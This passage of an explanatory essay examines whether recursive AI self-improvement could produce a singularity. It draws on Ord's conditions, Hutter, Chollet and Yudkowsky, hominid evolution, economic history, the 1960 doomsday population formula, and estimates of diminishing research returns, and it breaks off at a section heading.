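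When growth happens in steps, no formula for the gains can produce a singularity if every round takes the same amount of time, or if there is a minimum time per round. Suppose that each round adds the square of the current level. In continuous time this would be p = 2, which has a singularity. In steps, starting from 2, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds happen in ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so the level remains finite.

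The speed of self-reinforcing growth depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop. If each generation brings a 10 percent gain, as in Chalmers's induction, a tenfold rise takes 25 generations. That is 625 years if each generation lasts 25 years. The same machines, with the same gains, would arrive in just under four years if the first generation lasted two years and each later one lasted half as long as the one before. Chalmers describes this faster case as an intelligence explosion combined with a "speed explosion", in which each generation is 10 percent more intelligent and also thinks twice as fast. If this could continue indefinitely, there would be infinitely many generations within four years.

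The speed-up could hardly go on that long, because the twenty-fifth generation would have to get from first design to working machine in less than four seconds. If a generation can't take less than a month, the singularity disappears, but the tenfold rise still takes only about five and a half years, and a thousandfold rise about nine and a half. With a minimum of one year, they take 26 and 74 years. For the people living through it, the length of the shortest possible generation matters much more than the absence of a singularity.

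Self-improvement can level off if each gain is smaller than the last, however quickly the gains come. In McDermott's example, each gain is half the previous one, and the machine levels off near 1.21 times its starting intelligence, even if the generations get shorter so that infinitely many fit into four years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) makes the same point with larger gains. His machine improves itself forever but never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

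Ord puts the two requirements together in a theorem. When improvement comes in rounds, A has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The Zeno condition: the generation times add up to a finite total. (Zeno's paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.)
- The boundlessness condition: A grows past every finite level if there are enough rounds.

If the generation times do not add up to a finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If A is bounded, it stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times add up to a finite total and A is unbounded, infinitely many rounds happen by some date, and A passes every level before then.

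For a singularity, a machine's level must grow without limit, and its generation times must shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, but at 1/n^1.01 years it is finite. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a machine whose level A is multiplied by 2^A in every round, with the nth round taking 1/n years. It grows extremely fast but never has a singularity, because the total time is infinite. A machine that adds only 1/n to its level in the nth round does have one if the rounds take 1/n^1.01 years, because its level still grows without limit.

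The same contrast appears when the gains shrink more slowly, with each generation's gain equal to 10 percent divided by the generation's number (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on). Total growth then has no limit, but a tenfold rise takes about six billion generations. That would never happen in practice if all generations were equally long, but it would still happen within four years if each generation took half as long as the one before.

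Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds, and he thinks it very unlikely that they can shrink towards zero. Developing a successor to today's method of printing advanced chips might take decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it within seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He therefore expects a strong loop to normally produce super-exponential growth without a singularity.

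He warns against confusing generation time with doubling time, the time A takes to double. If each round adds far more than the last but takes just as long, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity. For example, monthly growth rates of 10 percent, 20 percent and 30 percent might look like the start of a singularity, but continuing that pattern would never produce one.

None of this refutes the singularity in Good's sense, which does not require infinity. Sandberg adds that a model can be useful even if its infinity is absurd. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain mathematical singularities, and physicists take these as signs of where the theories stop applying. He criticises economists who choose their equations to exclude explosive growth. One paper he quotes rejects every exponent except 1, because a higher one makes knowledge infinite at some future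 date and a lower one makes it zero at some past date. That reasoning assumes the equation holds for all time, which is a strong assumption for such a simple model.

### Ceilings

Growth may also run out of room. The standard equation for this, logistic growth, subtracts a term that is tiny at first and grows faster than A does:

rate of growth = kA - kA²/K

A rises almost exponentially at first, slows down about halfway, and levels off at K. The ceiling is hard to detect in the early data. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, A reaches 7.34 after 20 years with a ceiling of 1,000, and 7.39 with no ceiling. Super-exponential growth can level off in a similar way, so a good fit between an explosive model and the early data is little help in predicting how high the growth will go.

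Ord lists several places where machine intelligence might stop:

- Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, and can't predict chaotic systems very far ahead.
- There is only so much intelligence to be had from a given amount of energy and matter, and expanding beyond the solar system is slow.
- The best possible silicon chip, or the best possible neural network, may fall far short of what other designs could do.
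- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills.
- The first machines in the series may have flaws that stop the climb early.

Ord lists perfect rationality as just one possible end point for an intelligence explosion, though people who discuss such explosions sometimes assume it is the only one. Different explosions might end at different levels.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) goes further and asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He begins with a world that contains only noughts and crosses. Once a machine has found the perfect way to play, extra speed can't make it a more intelligent player. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line to the end takes far too much computing, so machines can keep getting closer without reaching it. Hutter then applies a formal measure of intelligence, roughly an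 agent's average success over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run.

Even if intelligence has a maximum, the rise towards it could look like an explosion to people if they are far below it. Hutter finds it more plausible that people are far below the maximum than near it, but says that he can't rule out that they are near it. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum, and little reason to think that the maximum is far above it.

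Taking both kinds of limit into account, Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might go:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

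Only the second phase is an avalanche, and it might account for little of the total rise. In the example with a minimum of one month, the generations stop getting shorter at the sixth, when the machine is less than twice as intelligent as at the start. Nearly all of the thousandfold rise happens at a steady 10 percent a month, which more than triples A every year. Most people would call that a singularity, although the growth rate has stopped rising. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

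### The scale of intelligence

All these results assume that A is a number, and it is far from clear how to put numbers on intelligence. Walsh observes that exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "grows exponentially" depends on how we measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale used to rate players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

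Ord partly answers this by pointing out that if a quantity grows past every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Someone looking for a singularity therefore does not have to choose between A and its logarithm, because both would become singular on the same date. The same is true of any two scales where growing without bound on one means growing without bound on the other.

The answer is only partial because some scales do not match in this way. If a system makes fewer and fewer errors until it makes none, the average time between its errors goes to infinity, but its reliability only rises to 100 percent. Ord thinks the same is largely true of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still be worse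 than people at learning on the job or coming up with new ideas. Hutter makes a similar point about chess. If perfect play counts as 1, a program's score I can rise steadily to 1 without exploding, but the same program's score goes to infinity if it is measured as 1/(1-I).

Another difficulty, which Ord acknowledges, is that super-exponential growth, unlike singular growth, is not preserved when the scale changes. A log A growth, for example, is double exponential on one scale but only exponential on the logarithmic one, so whether there is an avalanche without a singularity can depend on the scale. The answer therefore works for the kind of growth Ord thinks least likely but fails for the kind he thinks a strong loop would normally produce.

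The way around this is to talk about things that do not depend on a scale of intelligence. The date on which a machine first proves a certain theorem or runs a laboratory without help is the same on every scale, and so is the time between generations. The amount of computing needed to do a fixed piece of work can also be measured without such a scale, so a doubling of efficiency in this sense has a definite meaning. That may be why Jones's model is easier to apply to the efficiency of AI than to its intelligence, though efficiency, while more precise, is not a measure of intelligence.

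### Whose clock?

The speed of growth also depends on who measures it. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, where all new computing power goes into running everything faster. The minds and their surroundings speed up together, so they notice no change. If they can look outside, they see people slowing down. If the speed-up is strong enough, they experience an infinite amount of time within a finite amount of ours.

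Even the four-year explosion is slow when measured in the machines' own time. In the version of Solomonoff's argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, which Hutter quotes, each doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work. Twenty-five generations would take the machines 50 subjective years, with intelligence rising by a steady 10 percent every two years, while less than four years would pass outside.

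This only works perfectly if everything speeds up together. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster but depends on an ordinary chip factory would experience a one-month wait for new chips as more than 80 years. Hutter considers the case where an agent speeds up but its environment does not. The agent can think longer about each observation but gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and he suspects that the benefit of the extra thinking is limited.

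People watching an intelligence explosion from outside would not be much more reliable judges of it than those inside. Hutter expects that they would at first see the machines getting faster and perhaps more intelligent, but would soon be unable to follow them and might eventually be unable to tell their activity from noise. People can also see an explosion where there is none. Sandberg describes a machine whose intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. If people are good at distinguishing levels of intelligence near their own but bad at distinguishing low ones, they will notice little change for a long time, and then the machine will seem to shoot past them.

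## What evolution and human history show

Evolution and human history are real cases in which intelligence, or what it produces, has grown enormously. They offer some evidence on two questions we can't answer with equations: how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own improvement, and how long each round of improvement takes. Each case would count as an avalanche only if every improved system helped to make the next improvement, growth sped up, and that growth was fast compared with a human life.

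### Brains did not redesign themselves

Evolution fails the first test, since brains did not redesign the genes that built them. It also fails the third. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the standard formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With a 3 percent advantage and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and spreading takes 768 generations, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A computer programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

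Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors became more intelligent. A contest between two scorpions depends largely on their armour, while a contest between two humans is much more likely to depend on their brains. Yudkowsky suggests that the stronger selection created some positive feedback, but this only changed which mutations spread and didn't give anyone a way to produce better ones.

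Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that complexity and capability have risen at an accelerating pace since life began, because evolution builds new abilities by reusing old parts, and technology does the same with old inventions. On this view, a singularity would simply continue this trend. But Erden also defines a singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come so quickly that they transform the human condition on the scale of a human lifetime. Evolution has never done that, so even on Erden's account it is only a forerunner of a singularity.

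### What hominid brains suggest about returns

Yudkowsky thinks evolution is good evidence for an intelligence explosion because the loop was open, meaning that smarter brains did not make natural selection better at improving brains. Selection worked on the hominids, the human branch of the apes, in much the same way throughout, by random mutation and without foresight. If better minds had become drastically harder to find as minds improved, progress under this steady pressure should have slowed. On the dates he uses, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken about 32 million years.

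Humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky thinks the gain in ability is much more than fourfold. Most of that gain probably comes from how the brain works rather than its size, but the evolutionary record does rule out the idea that hominids needed a hundred times as much brain for a modest improvement.

He then imagines the mind improving itself, in place of natural selection, along the same curve of difficulty. If the mind is not intelligent enough to make useful changes, it gets stuck, but otherwise each change helps it find the next one sooner. He expects few minds to stay between these two outcomes for long.

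How much growth would speed up depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that intelligence rises in proportion to E^q, where E is the total effort put into improving it so far, and that a self-improving mind supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence. The growth exponent p is then 2 - 1/q. If q is 2, p is 1.5 and growth is singular. If q is 1, p is 1 and growth is only exponential. If q is one-half, p is 0 and growth doesn't speed up.

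Yudkowsky reads the record of hominid brain size as a straight line or a slight upward curve. But he adds that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time, which would make a constant return on effort look like a rising one. In that case q is about 1, and the record supports exponential growth, possibly very fast, but not an avalanche.

Nobody knows whether the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* was as large as the step to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky concedes that he has only a general impression from tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes. He also argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans had a close rival until fairly recently in the Neanderthals, who had brains about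 as large as ours and died out only some 40,000 years ago. The survival of just one human species may mainly show that the winner of this competition leaves little room for others.

Another possibility is that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger, so that hominids kept improving even though each unit of selection achieved less and less. Yudkowsky argues against this using formulas from population genetics. If the advantage from a typical mutation fell from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, its chance of spreading through the population would fall to 0.6 percent, and the time it took to spread would rise to about 7,700 generations. Many mutations can spread at once, but a mutation that is useful only in combination with another can't start spreading until the other is common. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so not much evolution would have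 happened in that time.

This is a good argument about fitness, but fitness is not the same as intelligence. If hominids strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in ability could have led to many more offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his case. A machine working out how proteins fold gets no similar advantage from being slightly better than other machines.

The selection effect noted by Shulman and Bostrom, that people can only look back from a planet where intelligence evolved, applies here too. Yudkowsky replies with an example about lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Most fail, but those who succeed will, on average, have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on the easiest. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps in evolution should be spread over the whole history of life, so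 the few million years since *Australopithecus* are unlikely to contain one.

Finally, a step that evolution completed quickly may still take engineers a long time. Evolution went from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* in far less time than it took to reach *Homo erectus*, but engineers might take 80 years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky calls this possible but says he would be astonished, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure and he thinks human intelligence is "the icing on top of the cake".

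Even if he is right about that, the fossil record only covers intelligence up to the human level. He extends the curve by arguing that there is no known reason for progress to become harder just above us, and that a mind which struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers is unlikely to be close to the best possible design. These arguments suggest there is room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly a machine could improve.

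### Human learning with the same brain

Human learning comes closer to passing the first test, because knowledge and tools help people to find more knowledge. Engineers, for example, need computers to design processors with billions of transistors. The brain, however, has hardly changed. Yudkowsky points out that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in almost everything except larger brains or faster neurons. He concludes that a machine that could make such improvements to itself should grow much faster than human civilisation has. But human history is weak evidence both for and against his view, because it contains no case in which the main designer improved.

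IQ scores come closest to measuring change in human ability itself. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people from 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Average scores rose by about 2.8 points per decade. They rose most, by about 4.1 points per decade, on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and least, by about 2.1, on tests of acquired knowledge.

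IQ scores rose by nearly 30 points in a century, but it is not clear which abilities improved. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, thought that modern life had trained people in the kind of abstract thinking that the tests require. He did not believe that the average person in 1900 was close to having an intellectual disability, as a literal reading of the scores would suggest, since that person would score around 70 today.

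In some countries the trend has since reversed. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) examines the scores of Norwegian military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. Brothers showed the same rise and fall, so a change in which families had more children can't explain it. Researchers have also reported declines in Denmark and Finland. A reversal in rich countries with good schools would be surprising if greater ability had been producing still greater ability. The gains look more like the effect of a changing environment on brains that stayed the same.

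### Does science already improve itself?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, used the slow progress of human knowledge to argue against the singularity. He argued that self-improving systems are already everywhere, so nobody has to speculate about how they behave. For example, better robots help to manufacture better robots, and money makes more money. He thought that science was the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and that it advances at a steady pace. He also argued that human intelligence resides mostly in tools, books and institutions, so a machine with a better brain would still depend on them and would not change the pace very much.

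The claim about science goes back to an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012). Chollet estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thinks physics made no more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He argues that the first people in a field make the easy and important discoveries. Each later discovery takes more effort, which cancels out the growing number of scientists and their better tools.

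He illustrates this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 units of effort to put into the best remaining discoveries. On average, the first contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, though the second researcher contributes over 60 percent less than the first, and the third only about 20 percent less than the second. The decline also follows largely from the set-up, since nobody can add to the list of discoveries. Chollet recognises that new fields open up in real life, but he assumes that they become harder to find in the same way.

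In Chollet's model of a self-improving AI, each discovery speeds up the search for the next one but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. As in McDermott's series of shrinking gains, the total approaches a limit, and the machine's rate of progress falls towards zero. The model's mathematics is right, but its conclusion is built into its assumptions. Chollet also admits that progress could look exponential for a while if there were enough big discoveries at the start.

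Yudkowsky, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's 2017 essay almost sentence by sentence in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that self-improving systems do not achieve exponential progress in practice, because something else always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes this, since the economy keeps growing exponentially as people find ways around bottlenecks. His example was that growth did not stop in the year 1200 for lack of wheat.

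This is a convincing answer to the general claim but a less convincing one about science, since an economy can grow exponentially while its understanding of physics advances at a constant rate. Yudkowsky writes that he broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, and he already suspected in 2013 that exponentially growing investment was producing roughly constant progress each year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have since measured falling research productivity in several industries. Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about the cause. Chollet blames the shrinking supply of good discoveries, while Yudkowsky mainly blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which have to learn everything from scratch in each generation. Machines that can copy what they know would escape much of the slowdown if Yudkowsky is right, but would reach it sooner if Chollet is.

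Neither of them has a good measure of scientific progress. Chollet relies on his impression of how important discoveries were, which raises the same problem of scale as putting numbers on intelligence.

Yudkowsky's other main reply is that a familiar feedback loop can become dangerous when it runs faster. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942 under Enrico Fermi, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The history of science might similarly be a slow version of a loop that could run much faster in machines.

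How much faster research would go depends on what else slows it down. Chollet held that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could run no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might be only 50 times as fast. By comparison, he thinks that computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a bottleneck may reduce a gain without removing it.

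Yudkowsky also doubts that a large civilisation is as hard to beat as Chollet suggests. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so adding brains does not add ability in proportion. After three days of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything humans had learned about Go. But a program can use the rules of Go to determine the winner immediately, while a machine that studies medicine has to wait to see how patients respond.

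Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) takes a position between the two. The post agrees with Chollet that the people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone, and finds the focus on intelligence unhelpful. But it says progress has become much faster as the economy has come to depend more on moving information than goods. It also agrees with the alarmists that technology people can't fully predict is worth worrying about.

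### Human growth did speed up

Chollet's picture of steady progress fits the last century better than the last ten thousand years. Over that longer period, the human population and economy grew faster and faster, although the human brain stayed the same.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. If each person is equally likely to have an idea, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas. In this model the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so p is 2.

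Kremer compared his theory with population estimates going back to one million BC. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also used a natural experiment from around 10,000 BC, when melting ice sheets raised sea levels and cut several populations off from one another. His theory predicts that the largest population would advance furthest. By 1500, before they were in regular contact again, Eurasia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, had died out. This order matches the prediction, although the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

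Hanson sees a few sudden jumps in the growth rate, whereas Kremer sees a smooth rise. In Hanson's account, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth was roughly exponential within each of these modes. The move to farming made growth more than 250 times as fast, and the move to industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another 60-fold increase would cut the doubling time to three months.

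Yudkowsky notes that Hanson expects the next doubling time to be between a month and a year, and objects that nobody can know so much from so little evidence. Two jumps are hardly enough to establish a pattern, and people who choose other parts of history as the best comparison get different answers. Hanson's version is still relevant because it would allow a dramatic increase in speed without runaway growth, since growth would be exponential again after the jump.

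David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to the smooth version with better statistics. He fitted an equation to estimates of total world output since 10,000 BC. The equation combines feedback with random shocks, so a plague or a lucky century can affect all later output. The growth rate rose roughly with the 0.55th power of output, which makes p about 1.55. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman treated the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as natural resources. When he added them to the model, he found that growth that can explode may also collapse. Growth in recent decades was also slower than his model predicted.

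These studies all depend on estimates for periods when nobody kept counts. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that most of the estimates before about 1500 are little better than guesses, and that the evidence for smooth acceleration comes mainly from the Industrial Revolution. The earlier data fit a smooth acceleration and a series of jumps about equally well. The US Census Bureau's collection of published estimates puts the world population at between 1 and 10 million in 10,000 BC and between 170 and 400 million in AD 1. Average growth between those dates could therefore have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.06 percent a year, and a rise in the growth rate within the period is even harder to detect.

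Even if Garfinkel's doubts are right, growth has sped up overall. It can't have been several percent a year since the Stone Age, or there would have been almost nobody at the start. But the doubts do undermine the inference that growth accelerates steadily, following a law that will continue to hold.

### The doomsday formula

One such law made a prediction precise enough to check. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) published it in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to population estimates for the previous two thousand years:

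population = 179 billion / (2026.87 - year)^0.99

The formula divides 179 billion by (2026.87 − year)^0.99, so the population becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, on 13 November 2026. As in Kremer's model, p is about 2, meaning that population growth is roughly proportional to the square of the population. For 2020, the formula gives 179 billion / 6.87^0.99, or about 27 billion people. The United Nations' figure is under 8 billion.

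| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula did well for longer than one might expect. Thirty years after its publication, the population was still higher than it predicted, so a test in 1990 might have suggested that doomsday would come slightly early. For early October 2026, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the actual population.

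Population growth had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 percent a year, and has since fallen below 1 percent. It fell because people had fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more confident that their children would survive, not because of famine. More ideas now led mainly to more wealth per person instead of more people, so population growth and new ideas no longer reinforced each other. Kremer had allowed for this in his model by letting population growth fall at high incomes.

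The formula would have failed even if birth rates had stayed high. For 2020 it implies population growth of 14 percent a year, a doubling about every five years. People can't have and raise children that fast, because each round of growth takes at least a human generation.

A similar feedback loop could start again if machines did the work that people did in Kremer's model. Wealth can buy more computers even when parents don't want more children, and a copy of an AI researcher doesn't take 20 years to grow up. This possibility is the best argument for treating the older history as relevant. Without such machines, even Yudkowsky is fairly sceptical of runaway growth. He finds it plausible that, with unchanged human brains and no other way of improving minds, technology would change the world about as much between 2000 and 2100 as between 1900 and 2000.

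### A closed loop that takes centuries

A process could also improve the brain itself and still be slow. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) imagines parents who choose and later design their children's genes. The children grow up more intelligent and design still more intelligent children. Unlike natural selection, this passes the first test, because the improved minds make the next improvements. Pearce describes the growth as accelerating but expects it to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He calls it a momentous discontinuity but not a "Biosingularity".

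The delay comes from the length of a human generation. If each 25-year generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would rise only about threefold in three centuries and 45-fold in a thousand years.

Pearce thinks adults could speed up the process by editing their own genes. "Biohackers" with good software would improve their own brains, then use the improved brains to find further changes. This would remove the 25-year minimum wait for children to grow up, but testing for side effects might cause another delay. Pearce mentions mice with extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, which learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. People would want to know about such effects before making the next change. Pearce says that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades, though he expects biohackers to go ahead without them.

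Designer children who design children would count as recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, which covers processes that explode, those that only speed up progress and those that soon fizzle out. Like the machines that took 1,225 years to reach superintelligence, this slower route counts as a singularity unless the definition requires growth to be fast compared with a human life. That requirement becomes awkward if Pearce is right that people will also master ageing, because a process that takes forty generations today might then fit into a single lifetime without running any faster.

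## Estimates of how fast research yields diminish

Machines would not have to wait 25 years for each new generation to grow up, but their improvement could still slow down because research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Better machines do more research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. Growth speeds up, as the avalanche assumption requires, only if the extra labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

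In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote this race as a fraction, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. One of Bostrom's several reasons to expect low recalcitrance is that people who had just built the first working brain simulation could soon make it run faster by leaving out detail. Thorstad finds this plausible, but says it only shows that the first gains might come quickly, as they often do with a new technology.

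Researchers have since tried to estimate both halves of the fraction. The most detailed recent analysis, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has more than twenty authors from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They base their estimate of the labour on OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factof ten either way, which leaves at least 2 million, compared with the thousands of people who now do this work. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more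 to run than today's systems.

### From the growth equation to r

How much progress such a workforce would make depends on how quickly the problems get harder. The usual starting point is Jones's model of research, which economists call semi-endogenous because growth comes from research within the model but fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising:

rate of growth of A = L^λ × A^(1-β)

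Here A is the quality of the software and L is the amount of research labour. If λ, the crowding parameter, is 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress. If β, the fishing-out parameter, is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate of A that the same researchers can achieve by about 30 percent.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. For this rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If labour doubles, A can therefore double λ/β times before growth falls back to its old rate. That ratio is the returns to research effort:

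r = λ / β

With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, r is 1.5, so each doubling of labour supports 1.5 doublings of A. If yearly effort has grown by a steady percentage, cumulative effort has grown in proportion, so r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Yudkowsky's q, which is about 1 judging by the hominid record, is the same quantity with λ set to 1.

Now suppose that machines do all the research, so that a doubling of A also doubles L. If r is 1.5, the doubled workforce could sustain the old growth rate through one and a half doublings of A, but A has only doubled once, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.5, the doubled workforce could keep up with only half a doubling, and growth slows down. The growth exponent that Ord derives for this case, 1 + λ - β, can be rewritten in terms of r:

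p = 1 + β(r - 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Papers use the letter r for both quantities, which is confusing because their values can differ. If r is 1.5, p is 1.5 when β is 1, but only 1.05 when β is 0.1. With an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, the singularity comes in year 20 in the first case and year 200 in the second.

An r below 1 would refute the avalanche assumption, but it would not show that machines can never become superintelligent. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes growth under decreasing returns as decaying towards zero, and Chan and colleagues write that progress "fades". That is true of the percentage growth rate, but in this equation A itself still passes every level eventually, whatever the value of p.

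### Harder problems, and how much harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first, which leaves the deeper, more cautious ones. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth.

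In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their colleagues measured the same trend across the American economy. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the amount of research behind it. For chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry increased its research effort eighteen-fold. For the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s.

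Thorstad treats the figure for chips as evidence against the singularity. It is evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled more than 21 times in the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years. Dividing the doublings in transistors by the doublings in effort gives an r of about 5. For the whole economy, where output per unit of input grew far more slowly than transistor counts, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about 0.3. Research productivity therefore fell steeply both for chips, where r is far above the threshold of 1, and for the whole economy, where it is far below.

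The value for chips is too high for the purpose here, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which also pays for equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only labour increases. A high r in the past also doesn't guarantee that progress will last. Chips had an estimated r of around 5 for four decades, but they may now be close to physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing them more tightly risks overheating, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. Most of the forecasters he cites thought that Moore's law would end in the 2020s or had already ended.

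Thorstad considers whether artificial researchers might escape diminishing yields. They would avoid one cause, the years each human researcher has to spend learning what is already known. But he regards the shrinking supply of easy discoveries as "a feature of problems, not agents", so changing the researcher doesn't remove it. He is right about that, but a new kind of researcher might still find some things easy that people find hard. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, makes a similar argument. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI systems have recently done well, where persistence and connections between neighbouring fields turned up many easy discoveries that people had missed. Such discoveries would speed up progress for a while, but they would run out too.

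### Estimates for AI research

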